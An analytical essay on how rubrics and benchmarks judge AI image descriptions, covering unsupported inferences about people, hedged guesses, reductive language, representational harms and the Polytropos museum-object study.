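Banning emotions from descriptions would leave out a lot. *Reading What Images Imply* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an award ceremony where the winner smiles at the trophy and the runner-up frowns at the medal. Describing the scene as "an award ceremony" leaves out how the people respond, and calling it "a happy occasion" is wrong about the runner-up. The paper's dataset has 7,406 such attitudes in 5,239 images. For each one, annotators recorded who holds it, what it concerns, which visible behaviour expresses it, and whether it is positive, negative or neutral. They also drew boxes around the evidence.

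This makes it possible to check whether models can point to their evidence. Qwen3.8-27B, the best open model without extra training, scored 61.24 for describing the attitudes in words, on a 0–100 scale that combines precision and recall as SPICE does. Its score fell to 15.50 when it also had to get the polarity right and place the boxes accurately. On a subset of 100 images, GPT-5.5's score fell from 57.08 to 6.03. The models may not have been guessing, because the typical box for an expression covers only 2% of the image, and a model can easily miss it while still responding to the right face. But the results suggest that asking a model to mark its evidence is not yet a reliable way to check its inferences. The answer key also contains interpretations that annotators thought the image supported, which may not be what the people in it felt.

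When a description states a relationship between people, it usually has too little evidence. Two people exchanging rings in wedding clothes are very likely a couple, but two people standing near each other could have almost any relationship, and a woman with a baby could be its aunt or nanny. The description can nearly always say what is visible instead, such as "a woman holding a baby".

Clothing and setting give some evidence of a person's occupation. Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to mark "teacher" as unsupported unless the image makes it very clear, for instance by showing a man in front of a classroom of students. Hospital scrubs suggest that someone works in health care, but not whether that person is a doctor or a nurse.

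In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) tested models on such ambiguities. They used an image generator to make 50 scenes in four versions each, with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, keeping everything else as similar as possible. In 20 of the scenes, the person could have either of two jobs, one that mostly men do and one that mostly women do. They asked four models from 2023 to choose between the two jobs. They scored an answer +1 for the male-dominated job, −1 for the female-dominated one and 0 for anything else, including a refusal, and averaged 120 answers for each gender. All four models leaned towards the male-dominated jobs for men and the female-dominated jobs for women.

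Fraser and Kiritchenko chose the pairs using US labour statistics, so a model that guessed according to those statistics would be right more often than chance. But its mistakes would keep affecting the same people. For example, it would identify most male pilots correctly but call the female pilots flight attendants.

When a question is ambiguous, the paper lets a model either say that the image doesn't settle it or rely on another cue, such as a business suit, and answer the same way for all four versions. Swapping the person while keeping the scene is a good way to catch a stereotype, and it would work for other traits too, including disability. But passing the test doesn't show that an inference is warranted. A model that called everyone in scrubs a doctor would treat all four people alike and would still be guessing. The question about jobs also pushed models to guess by requiring them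 to choose only one, whereas a model writing a free description could mention the scrubs without naming a job.

Guesses about intentions can be more serious. Ten of the scenes are ambiguous in this way. For example, a person in a ski mask could be a skier or a robber, and a person opening a window could be the homeowner or a burglar. "A person opens a window from outside" would be enough. Some images do support a motive, though. Mickus and colleagues accept "He looks sad because he lost his job" if the man looks sad and the picture also shows a termination notice and him packing up his office.

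Gender and ethnicity fit the four classes less well, because a person's appearance doesn't establish their identity. One of Abbott's test images was a stock photograph whose title described the subject as a young African-American transgender person but didn't specify how they identified. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "person", MiniCPM-V wrote "African American woman", Llama 3.2 described two young Black men, and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused. "Two" is a hallucination. "Woman" is a guess that the picture can't confirm, and MiniCPM-V switched to "person" when the prompt included a paragraph on inclusive language. The test used one photograph with one try per prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often each model responds this way.

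The annotation guidelines for SHEEP list calling a man a woman as a misdescription, just like calling a taxi a bus. This rule works only when the person's gender is clear from the image. Even "a woman at a market stall" depends on interpreting someone's face, hair and clothes. A very strict rubric would require "a person at a market stall", which is safer but omits something many readers would want to know.

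An image can show a person's skin tone but not their nationality, so "Chinese" and "African-American" usually need a cue beyond the person's looks. Describers can also be unfair without guessing. Among photographs whose descriptions mention a baby, Van Miltenburg found 504 of white babies, 66 of Asian babies and 36 of Black babies. At least one description mentioned race or ethnicity for five of the white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the Black babies (11%). The counts are tiny, but they fit a pattern of writers treating white as the default. A check for unsupported statements would miss this pattern because each description can be accurate on its own.

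### Does "appears to be" excuse a guess?

Models often hedge their guesses, as in "a man who appears to be her husband". Metrics differ in whether they penalize hedged guesses.

Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, argue that naming an object is different from asserting that it is present. "Possibly a remote control" mentions a remote control without quite claiming that there is one. They collected 25,497 object mentions from five models' captions and labelled those that don't assert the object is present, including hedges, negations ("no cars are visible"), pictures of objects and statements of purpose ("a bench for people to sit on"). They applied CHAIR, which ignores the wording around an object's name, and THRONE, a newer metric in which a language model judges whether the caption implies that the object exists. The two metrics counted 49% to 62% of hedged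 mentions as hallucinations, depending on the captioning model.

This distorts comparisons. For the four newer captioning models in the study, Hsu and colleagues estimate that mentions of these four kinds make up 28–37% of what CHAIR counts as hallucinated. A developer could improve a model's score by training it to express less doubt, without making it more accurate.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that whether a hedge counts as a claim is "a matter of convention", and Mickus and colleagues chose a different convention. Their annotators leave "it looks like" unmarked but judge the claim that follows, so in "appears to be her husband" they would mark "husband".

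For guesses about people, that convention seems better. "A small dark object, possibly a remote control" tells the reader what is visible and that the object is hard to identify. "Appears to be her husband" describes nothing visible, and the guess could just as well have been "brother". A blind reader can't tell whether "appears" is based on a half-hidden wedding ring or on no evidence.

If a rubric excused every hedged guess, a model could get a perfect score by putting "appears to" in front of each one, but a rubric that ignored hedges would not reward a model for signaling doubt. Raters can avoid both problems by classifying each statement as if it were unhedged, then recording separately whether it was hedged. The rubric can then still penalize hedged guesses, but less than unhedged ones. Raters should also watch for hedges on plain facts, since "she appears to be in what may be a wheelchair"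 wrongly suggests that a clear photograph is blurry.

Even recognising hedges takes some care. Hsu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the mentions, and two people checked a sample. They agreed with its label for 98.9% of negations but only 82.6% of hedges.

### Two opposite rules

Some rubrics allow an inference unless something contradicts it, and others forbid it unless something supports it.

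Huang, Lian and colleagues (2026) take the permissive approach in *OneEmo*. They train a model, also called OneEmo, to recognise emotions, intentions, humour and sarcasm, and to respond with empathy. During part of the training, a video model lists the visible facts in a clip and an LLM judge compares OneEmo's written reasoning with the list. Under the judge's prompt, "inferring internal states from visual cues is permitted" as long as the inferences don't contradict the listed facts.

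The model's job is to identify feelings and intentions, so a ban on inferring them would rule out the correct answers. The judge works from a list that can't include everything in the clip, so a detail missing from the list may well be real.

Even with this rule, an inference that nothing supports and nothing contradicts could get a 5, a 3 or a 2, depending on which anchor the judge follows. A 5, the top score, requires reasoning with no clear contradictions and no substantial hallucinations. A 3 is for reasoning in which some important inferences are "weakly grounded", and a 2 is for reasoning with several significant claims that lack a basis.

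*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025), a benchmark of questions about news images, takes the strict approach. Its judge penalises demographic inferences that lack visible and textual grounds, and requires the model to state its uncertainty. Its faithfulness rubric counts a made-up detail as an error even if it is plausible.

They worry that cues such as clothing, age and skin colour can trigger stereotypes. A stereotype can make a guess about a stranger seem plausible, so plausibility doesn't show that the guess is free of stereotyping. Rejecting only the guesses that the image contradicts wouldn't help either, because a photograph of a woman in a boardroom will rarely disprove that she is the secretary.

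The permissive rule would probably accept "cheerful" in a description of the market photograph, because nothing contradicts it, while the strict rule would count it as an error. "Husband" is not an internal state, so the OneEmo judge might treat it as a minor unsupported detail, which still allows a 4 out of 5. The permissive rule suits a model whose task is to read emotions, but in a rubric for general descriptions it would excuse most of the guesses the rubric is meant to catch. The strict rule is therefore the better starting point, but it needs an exception for emotions with a clear cue. Otherwise, it will penalise a description for saying that the runner-up looks disappointed.

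### The news-image benchmark

Narayanan and colleagues collected photographs from Google News feeds in July 2024, limited to outlets such as Reuters, the BBC, Fox News and Al Jazeera. They paired each image with an open-ended question, making 1,343 pairs. A language model drafted the reference answers and the labels for age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and sport, and people verified them. Fifteen models then answered the questions and gave two or three sentences of reasoning for each answer. GPT-4o judged the answers with access to the image and the question.

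The paper says the rubric has six dimensions but names only three: bias, answer relevance and faithfulness to the image. The results table lists accuracy instead of relevance. The appendix treats the two as the same and defines the score as the share of statements that are relevant to the question, so a wrong answer could still have high "accuracy". Here are the results for all 15 models, sorted by faithfulness. Lower is better for bias, and higher is better for the other two.

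| Model | Faithfulness | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 81.67 | 17.10 | 80.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.96 | 15.19 | 85.97 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 78.68 | 16.79 | 82.02 |
| InternVL2.5 | 73.50 | 12.97 | 79.98 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72.28 | 11.37 | 71.03 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 70.00 | 13.38 | 70.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 68.98 | 9.46 | 71.18 |
| PaliGemma | 67.93 | 19.60 | 58.71 |
| LLaVA v1.6 13B | 67.73 | 11.82 | 68.66 |
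| GLM-4V-9B | 65.71 | 11.96 | 72.47 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 63.80 | 11.01 | 67.87 |
| Aya Vision | 56.78 | 9.84 | 83.76 |
| LLaVA v1.6 7B | 56.67 | 12.23 | 56.05 |
| Molmo-7B | 56.38 | 13.31 | 63.54 |
| MAGMA | 53.01 | 11.52 | 47.61 |

Across all 15 models, the more faithful ones tended to be somewhat more biased (the correlation is about 0.52). Phi-4 was the most faithful but had the second-worst bias score, while Qwen2.5-VL had the best bias score but was middling on faithfulness. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that models like Qwen2.5-VL reduce bias by avoiding demographic claims, which makes their answers less informative. That is plausible, but they ran no significance tests, and a correlation across 15 models could be largely due to chance.

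The two scores can differ partly because they have different denominators. Faithfulness is the share of all claims that the source supports, while bias is the share of opinions that are biased. An answer with nine visible facts and one stereotyped opinion would score 90 for faithfulness and 100 for bias, which is the worst possible bias score.

GPT-4o probably didn't calculate these ratios, so the published figures are likely closer to overall impressions than to counts. The rubric also gives verbal anchors, under which a score of 10–29 means subtle bias and 80–100 means overt discrimination. A single mild stereotype could get 100 by the formula and 15 by the anchors. In the rubric's example, a neutral sentence about an executive and an assistant gets a bias score of 4.3, which would take at least 23 opinions under the formula.

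The same caveat applies to the breakdown by attribute. Averaged over the models, bias was highest for questions about occupation, at about 21, followed by gender at 18, age at 17, sport at 12 and race at 9. Occupation questions also had the highest average faithfulness. According to the paper's discussion, models inject assumptions about race and gender in particular, but race has the lowest average bias score in the paper's table.

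All 15 models are now old, so the ranking doesn't help in choosing a current one. The benchmark also tests short answers to questions rather than free descriptions, which give a model more room to guess but less reason to. Its design is still useful, with separate scores for the faithfulness and bias of the same answer.

### Counts and rates

Suppose one model writes a description with 30 statements, three of them unsupported, and another writes one with six statements, two of them unsupported. The first description has more unwarranted assumptions, but they make up 10% of its statements, compared with 33% in the second.

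Which figure matters depends on what someone wants to know. The count measures how many guesses a reader will come across. The rate measures how far the reader can trust any one statement. Length affects the count heavily. Even at the same rate, long descriptions are more likely to contain at least one guess. If each statement has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability of at least one guess among $n$ statements is

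$$1-0.9^n,$$

which is 47% for six statements and 96% for 30.

Either figure alone is easy to manipulate. A model can lower its count by writing less, for example only "a woman at a market stall". It can lower its rate by adding safe statements. Ten more remarks about colours and shapes would take the first description from 3 in 30 (10%) to 3 in 40 (7.5%) without removing any guesses.

The rate also depends on what counts as one statement. The guessing description reads: "A cheerful florist in a wheelchair arranges tulips at the stall she has run for years, while her husband keeps an eye on her." A rater who splits it into two clauses will find a guess in each, for a rate of 100%. Another might split it into nine claims: the wheelchair, the tulips, the stall, the man's presence, her work as a florist, her mood, her years at the stall, the marriage and the man's watchfulness. If that rater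 accepts "florist" as a reasonable inference, four of the nine claims are unsupported, for a rate of 44%.

A rubric therefore has to define the unit before raters start counting, and the usual choice is the smallest fact that a rater can check separately. Raters will still disagree about some of these facts. When Mickus and colleagues asked three people to mark hallucinations in randomly chosen model answers, their agreement on whether an answer contained any was only 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

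## Reductive language: when a person or object becomes a single trait or type

A rater checking for unsupported statements will find none in the wheelchair-only description, "A wheelchair user sits in a black manual wheelchair with large rear wheels", because everything it mentions is visible in the market photograph. But someone who read it without seeing the photograph wouldn't know the scene was a market, and might well imagine a page from a medical supplies catalogue.

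Reductive language presents a person or object mainly as one trait or as a typical member of a category. With people, the trait is often a disability, an ethnicity or a gender. Reductive descriptions of objects usually focus on the category. For example, "a traditional Chinese vase" fits thousands of vases and leaves out details such as the vase's shape, its glaze or a crack near its rim.

One rough test is to cross out the suspect trait and everything that elaborates on it, then see what is left. The wheelchair-only description becomes "someone sits", but "A woman in a wheelchair puts yellow tulips into a bucket" is still a decent description without "in a wheelchair". Removing "traditional Chinese" from the vase description leaves only "a vase".

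### Brevity, insult, stereotype and omission

Short descriptions aren't automatically reductive. "A woman at a market stall" leaves out nearly everything, but it doesn't let a single trait define her. Extra length doesn't by itself make a description less reductive, since a second sentence about armrests and spokes would make the wheelchair-only description worse.

Reductive descriptions are often polite, so checking for offensive words won't catch them. A description can also insult someone without reducing them to a single trait, as in "a scruffy woman puts yellow tulips into a bucket". Presenting a disability as a misfortune is a separate fault, which some rubrics score as deficit framing.

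A stereotype is an oversimplified belief about a group. The description that mentions only the wheelchair is reductive, but it doesn't express a stereotype because it makes no claim about what wheelchair users are like. The guessing description may well express one, if the model assumed that a woman in a wheelchair needs a husband to watch over her, but it is less reductive because it also says she is arranging tulips. Reductive language and stereotypes often occur together, presumably because a describer who has noticed only a person's category can draw further details only from the stereotype.

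Omission is the hardest fault to separate from reduction, because every reductive description omits a lot. Leaving out the wheelchair altogether is also an omission, and many readers would want to know about it, but a description is reductive only if it overemphasizes one trait and neglects the rest. *Making Womanness Striking* (2024), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes this combination in how people think of philosophers. Women come to mind less readily than men when someone draws up a reading list, yet when people do think of them, their gender is central, whereas people aren't used to thinking of Socrates as a male philosopher.

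### How a true description can be reductive

*A Woman First and a Philosopher Second* (Whiteley, 2023), a philosophy paper, makes the fullest argument that emphasizing a truth about someone can be wrong. It collects complaints from people who feel that others see them mainly in terms of one social identity. The painter Jean-Michel Basquiat objected, "I am not a Black Artist. I am an artist." Nathan Liu, who is blind, got perfect grades, acted in plays and joined clubs, but remained "the blind kid" to those around him. Liu objects that people pay more attention to his blindness than to his other traits, a problem Whiteley calls "relative attentional surplus on the wrong property".

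For image descriptions, the argument would go like this:

1. A description mentions only some of what is true of an image, and it mentions some things earlier and at greater length than others.
2. Readers treat that selection and order as a guide to what matters.
3. So a text that contains only true statements can lead readers to think of a person mainly as one trait.
4. Thinking of people mainly in terms of a trait that has little to do with their choices, abilities or personality is disrespectful.
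5. So a description can be entirely true and still wrong the person it describes.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second is an empirical claim, and Whiteley supports a similar one with psychological research on how the order of information affects people. It seems especially plausible for blind readers, who may have only the text to rely on, whereas sighted readers can also see the tulips.

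The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Whiteley bases it on what it means to recognise someone as a person, which includes seeing that they reason, have a personality, and set and pursue their own goals. One of her examples is Monika Korra, a Norwegian runner who survived a kidnapping and rape and wants people to know her as a runner. Whiteley thinks that making the rape Korra's most prominent trait is disrespectful in itself. It may also have bad effects, such as bringing victim-blaming ideas to mind.

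Someone who rejects the fourth premise can still accept the weaker conclusion that the description misleads readers about what is in the picture. This conclusion is enough for a rubric, and it is the only one that applies to a vase, which has no goals or personality to respect.

Unlike Korra's colleagues, who can find out that she runs, a model looking at the woman in the market can't know what she cares about. Her activity is probably the best visible evidence of her choices, which is a good reason to mention the tulips early. She might also regard her disability as central to who she is. Whiteley notes that a US disability-employment network once recommended "person who is blind" over "blind person", but later advised people to ask, which a model can't do. Changing the word order within a phrase also does little to prevent reductive language. "A woman who uses a wheelchair sits in a wheelchair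 with large rear wheels" puts the woman first and is just as reductive.

### The objection that every short text selects

If a publisher allows only 125 characters of alt text, the writer has to leave out most of the picture, and the details that remain will represent all of it. A rubric that penalised descriptions just for being selective would therefore be useless.

But a lack of space doesn't explain the wheelchair-only description. It is 13 words long, while "A woman in a wheelchair puts yellow tulips into a bucket" also covers what she is doing and is only 11.

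With even shorter texts, it helps to imagine the same scene without the trait. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a wheelchair arranging tulips at a market stall, and a model writes "A wheelchair user at a market stall." If the model would have written "A woman arranges tulips at a market stall" had she been sitting on a stool, the wheelchair has displaced the activity. Fraser and Kiritchenko made this kind of swap with gender and race.

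The purpose of the description matters too. On a wheelchair manufacturer's website, the wheelchair-only description would be about right. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, give an example where the group trait is central to the picture. If a system labels a photograph of marching suffragists "people", "walking" and "street", the labels are correct but omit that these are women protesting about how society treats women. A rule against mentioning group traits would make a description of this photograph worse.

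The objection is strongest against verdicts on a single short text, because some reduction is visible only across many texts. Katzman and colleagues discuss image-tagging systems that tend to label men with professions and women with aspects of their appearance. They consider this harmful even if every label is correct. In *How do image description systems describe people?*, van Miltenburg (2020) examined captions by nine systems from 2016 and 2017. The captions mentioned attractiveness almost only for women and children, hair colour only for women, and ethnicity only for Asian people. "A beautiful blonde lady" might be defensible for one photograph. Some of this evidence is thin, since only one of the nine systems mentioned ethnicity.

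### Five representational harms

Fairness researchers call these problems representational harms. A system causes one when its output affects how people see a social group, rather than denying its members a job or a loan. Katzman and colleagues sorted the harms that image tagging can cause into types, and *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) applied an earlier version of that list to captions. The earlier version has five types. The published version has four, and treats the denial of self-identification as a harm to an individual that can lead to the others.

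| Harm | What the system does | Example | Overlap with reductive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Gives people an identity without their consent | It assigns a gender on the basis of a face | Only if the label dominates the description |
| Reifying social groups | Treats a group as natural, fixed and visible | It offers "man" and "woman" as the only options | Some, since both present people as members of a category |
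| Stereotyping | Repeats an oversimplified belief that supports a social hierarchy | It calls a female doctor a nurse | Considerable when true statements keep favouring one kind of trait |
| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group or things associated with it | It names European dishes but labels African ones "food" | Considerable for objects; for people, often the opposite fault |
| Demeaning | Presents a group as less worthy of respect | It labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" | Considerable when a word such as "female" replaces "woman" |

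None of the five is the same as reduction, so a rubric that uses the list still has to define reductive language separately. Fixing one harm can also cause another. Removing every identity label avoids reifying groups but erases them, and Katzman and colleagues suggest that developers of a system for blind users might reasonably consider erasure the worse of the two. Deleting the wheelchair from the market description would likewise avoid reduction but cause erasure. Appearance words may not be neutral substitutes for identity labels either. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calls their neutrality an untested assumption.

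A text can also be reductive even if no one has measured any harm from it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes between the words a system produces, what those words do (describe or belittle someone, for example), and their effects on an audience. Raters can judge the words and, with some effort, what they do, but researchers would have to study readers to learn whether a description makes them think less of wheelchair users.

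### Counting harms in captions

Wang and colleagues tested VinVL, then a leading captioning system, on 17,360 images from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with cleaned-up alt text. They compared up to four stages for each image: labels by people, labels by the system, captions by people and captions by the system. This helps locate the source of a fault. For example, if people's captions mention a woman's tie and VinVL's caption omits it, the human captions can't be the source.

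For stereotyping, they first looked for words that a caption shouldn't contain, because a model may have filled a gap with a stereotype. A word counted if it referred to something a picture can't show, was more specific than the human labels, or named something absent. By this standard, 65% of VinVL's COCO captions and 79% of its Conceptual Captions ones contained at least one bad word. Those are upper bounds, and very loose ones, since writing "street" where the label was "road" could count as too specific. To find likely stereotypes among all these words, Wang and colleagues calculated

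$$P(\text{group},\text{word})-P(\text{group})\,P(\text{word}),$$

which is zero if the word and the group occur together only as often as chance would predict. They kept words for which the result exceeded 0.005 for some group, then ranked them by how often the system used them wrongly. A person still has to decide which cases involve a stereotype.

Their second technique comes closer to measuring reduction because it considers only correct mentions. For each of up to 500 common object types, they modelled whether a caption mentioned an object that was in the image, controlling for the size and position of the objects. They found that the perceived gender of the largest person made a difference for 23 object types, and perceived skin tone for 20. For example, captions mentioned ties less often when that person was a woman and dresses less often when it was a man, though some of those dresses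 belonged to women in the background. With 500 tests at the 95% level, about 25 such differences would appear by chance. Some object types had too little data to test, so the expected number is lower, but many of the 23 could still be noise.

Wang and colleagues used word lists to search VinVL's captions for demeaning language. They flagged none of the captions for COCO and 28 of those for Conceptual Captions. When they included captions containing a word with any sense on the lists, the totals rose to 977 and 613. One flagged caption is "portrait of a crazy clown", but the picture may simply show a clown. They also checked whether captions left out people with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.6.

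The fourth technique for measuring demeaning language is to count uses of "female" as a noun, as in "the female walked into the room". The rationale is that this usage reduces a woman to one aspect of her identity, such as her reproductive ability. It appeared in none of VinVL's COCO captions and in 33 of the human-written ones. This doesn't necessarily mean VinVL is better at avoiding it, because its captions were less varied than people's and there were only a fifth as many.

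The wheelchair-only description would pass nearly all of these tests. It mentions a person, adds no objects that aren't in the image and contains no offensive words. A human rubric from the same period, *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), would probably miss the fault too. It scores precision and recall, then deducts points for problems such as non-inclusive language about people. The description would lose points for recall, as "A woman at a market stall" would, but probably none for its wording.

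### Evidence from related tasks

Language models tend to dwell on an identity once a prompt mentions it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested text-only models by having them describe themselves as members of various demographic groups. Words such as "heritage" and "culture" set the self-descriptions apart for non-White groups, as did "gender" and "identity" for nonbinary people. Indicating the group through a name, or using an interview format, lowered the share of stereotyped descriptions. This suggests that the explicit label is part of the problem, because it gives the model an obvious topic.

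Similarly, when researchers told AI tools that the person in a picture was non-binary and autistic, the tools' stories and biographies often gave that person a diversity-related career, such as "diversity and inclusion consultant" (*Prompt injections as a tool for preserving identity in GAI image descriptions*, 2025). There is less reason to mention a career in an image description, though, than in an invented story or biography.

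The phrase "reductive archetypes" comes from *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), which reports eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. The participants looked at images that text-to-image models generated from prompts for disabled people, and found that the models kept presenting the same archetypes for different disabilities. One of their suggestions was to show several varied images for each prompt. An image generator creates everything in the picture, whereas a model that describes a photograph only selects what to mention. The study is therefore good evidence that disabled people recognise reduction and object to it, but it doesn't show how often image descriptions are reductive.

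### Polytropos: turning descriptions back into images

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, a benchmark dated 22 November, try to measure reduction without a rubric. They work with museum objects, and the procedure has five steps:

1. A vision-language model writes a short museum-style description of an object.
2. An image generator draws the object from that text alone.
3. A recogniser, GPT-4.1-mini, looks only at the drawing and names a culture.
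4. Another model, DeepSeek-Flash, decides whether that answer matches the museum's record.
5. The recogniser also names a culture for the original photograph, as a comparison.

Suppose a model describes a chipped Greek jar with an unusual scene on it as "an ancient Greek amphora with painted figures". The generator will probably draw a typical amphora, without the chip or the unusual scene, and the recogniser will probably label it "Greek". If descriptions regularly omit such details, the drawings should be easy to place in a culture but hard to match to a particular object.

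The 374 objects come from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, and include ceramics, metalwork, paintings and sculptures. Five models described each object, for a total of 1,870 descriptions, and museum curators had already described 230 of the objects. Jiang and colleagues started with fifteen models and kept those that wrote well-formed text for more than 90% of the objects in a larger collection. This excluded GPT-5.4 and left mostly small or fast models, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

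The recogniser named the recorded culture for 52.14% of the photographs and for 54.55% to 59.09% of the drawings, depending on which model wrote the description. In the table, a culture is "lost" if the recogniser got it right only from the photograph and "gained" if it got it right only from the drawing. The last two columns come from a test in which a language model tried to identify the specific object from its description.

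| Description by | Culture recognised (374 objects) | Lost (230 objects) | Gained (230 objects) | Object identity claimed (230 objects) | Identity confirmed (230 objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.09% | 10.43% | 15.22% | 12.61% | 6.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.75% | 9.57% | 14.35% | 7.83% | 4.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.88% | 10.00% | 11.30% | 12.61% | 6.09% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 54.81% | 11.74% | 11.30% | 12.61% | 7.39% |
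| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 54.55% | 9.13% | 10.87% | 13.04% | 4.35% |
| Curators | – | 11.74% | 10.87% | 32.61% | 9.57% |

With $G$ cultures gained and $L$ lost among $n$ objects, the net change is

$$\frac{G-L}{n}.$$

For GPT-4.1-mini on the full set, this is $(51-25)/374$, or 6.95 percentage points. Only that figure and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 5.61 points have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The averages are small, but between 16% and 21% of objects changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

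The other half of the claim is that the descriptions lose the particular object. The recogniser offered an identification of the specific object for 10 of 374 photographs (2.67%) and 9 of 1,821 drawings (0.49%). The drop therefore rests on only 19 identifications, and museum catalogues confirmed just four of them, three from photographs and one from a drawing. Even if the descriptions had been perfect and the generator had redrawn every object exactly, the recogniser would presumably have made a confirmed identification less than 1% of the time. It can rarely identify these objects even from photographs, so the test can't show how much of each one a description preserves. A contrast set would work better, with the recogniser trying to match each drawing to the right photograph from a set showing several objects of the same type and culture.

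The paper's seven case studies contain the best evidence that descriptions lose what is distinctive about an object. One is about a set of nineteenth-century Chinese wall panels. According to the case notes, someone chose slabs of stone whose natural patterns resembled landscapes, then had them cut and mounted. The model described them as landscapes in ink on stone, in the "literati painting tradition". If the notes are right, the model reduced a very unusual object to a familiar kind of painting, and also made a factual error that an ordinary hallucination check might catch.

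Another case is less convincing. Readers felt that a description of an album by the painter Wang Jian gave too much space to tradition and too little to the trees and rocks in the foreground. But the description also mentions bare trees, pavilions, layered peaks and a gift inscription, and it would easily still work without its references to tradition. Jiang and colleagues offer the cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common such problems are.

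### Models and curators

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models lose about as many cultures as curators do but gain more, which moves objects towards what is typical of their culture. The difference is small. Among the 230 objects that curators had also described, the curators' texts and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gained 25 cultures, and two other models gained 26. Only GPT-4.1-mini, with 35, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 33, clearly gained more. On these objects, the 95% interval for the net change includes zero for all five models and for the curators.

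The procedure slightly favours the conclusion. The image generator refused to draw 42 of the 1,150 model descriptions of these objects, usually a sign that they had triggered its safety filter, and every refusal counted as a failure to recognise the culture. It refused none of the curators' texts, because Jiang and colleagues had already dropped objects whose curator text it wouldn't draw. Without refusals and "unknown" answers, recognition is 55% to 60% for the models' descriptions and 53% for the curators'.

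The curators' descriptions were better for identifying a particular object. The language model offered an identification from their descriptions in 75 cases, compared with 18 to 30 for each vision-language model, but many of these identifications were wrong or too vague to check. Catalogues confirmed 22 for the curators and 10 to 17 for the models, so the curators still led, but by much less.

### Could the image generator cause the effect?

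The comparison with photographs can't settle this, because photographs involve neither a description nor a generator, and either could cause a difference between a photograph and a drawing. A generator also has to invent whatever the text leaves out, and the complaints in Mack's focus groups suggest that it will often invent typical details.

An earlier pilot by Jiang and colleagues shows three ways a drawing can go wrong. In one case, the text described a wall light as having symmetrical arms and a classical mask, when the real one had uneven branches and animal heads. In another, a portrait on a jar faced the wrong way because the text hadn't specified a direction. In the third, the generator added lids to vases that had none in the photograph. All three errors would make a drawing look less like the original, but a better description would reliably have prevented only the first two.

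The curators' texts provide a partial check, since they went through the same generator. If the generator alone made everything more typical, the drawings made from them should also have been easier to recognise than the photographs. Recognition fell by 0.87 points, but the 95% interval (−6.96 to +4.78) includes an increase as large as GPT-4.1-mini's on the same objects, so the check can't rule out the generator as the cause of that increase.

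The models' instructions are another possible cause. The models were told to put cultural significance ahead of visual form and not to describe everything visible, but also to include at least one feature specific to the object. They also received catalogue data, which included the culture for 328 of the 750 objects in the larger collection. A model could copy "Japanese" from the catalogue, the generator could draw something recognisably Japanese, and the culture would count as gained even if the model had barely used the photograph. The results might be quite different with the plain request "Describe this image in detail."

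The recogniser adds some uncertainty. GPT-4.1-mini, which served as the recogniser, also wrote the descriptions with the largest gain, so it may be good at picking up its own cues. Its answers also depend on the prompt's wording. When an earlier prompt asked for an object's title, culture, period, origin and maker together, its answers matched the recorded culture for 57.75% of the same photographs, 5.6 points more than when it was asked only for the culture. Only one of the five models' sets of drawings scored above 57.75%. Some mismatches also have little to do with the descriptions. The museums record 99 of the 100 objects from the Americas as "American", but the recogniser got only 25% of them right from the photographs, in part because it mistook American work in European styles for European work.

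Extra drawings would help separate these causes. Jiang and colleagues made only one per description, so some of the 16% to 21% of objects that changed outcome may have done so by chance. Drawing the same text several times would show how many. Drawings from very detailed descriptions written by people would show whether the generator can reproduce a particular object at all. A bare prompt such as "a Japanese woodblock print" would show how typical its drawings are when the text names only the type.

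## Who decides what a good description is

Whether "a woman in a wheelchair" is a useful detail or a reductive label depends partly on who is judging. The woman might want the wheelchair mentioned, or she might be tired of hearing about it. A blind reader might want to know whatever sighted people can see, and a publisher might have a house rule. Rubric writers usually take their criteria from published standards, experts, the people who read descriptions and the people in the pictures.

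Published standards are convenient because everyone can consult the same text, and researchers have used disability standards to audit fifteen models. But standards tend to be general. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a description should convey the most important information that the surrounding text doesn't already give. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's Complicated* that such guidance left writers to work out when and how to describe a person's appearance. Museums, charities and individual bloggers have filled some of the gaps. Edwards's dissertation on how people produce alt text, *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice* (2023), notes that academic guidelines often draw on research with users, but that researchers have rarely checked whether novice writers can follow them.

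Experts know things that other raters don't. A curator, for example, can tell natural stone patterns from an ink painting. But experts may know little about what a blind visitor wants to hear about an object.

### Sighted raters as stand-ins

Sighted people have supplied many of the ratings that researchers use to check automatic scores, even though accessibility is a common reason for developing image descriptions. *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022) also collected judgments from blind and low-vision people. It found that whether a description makes an image accessible depends on where the image appears, which CLIPScore doesn't take into account.

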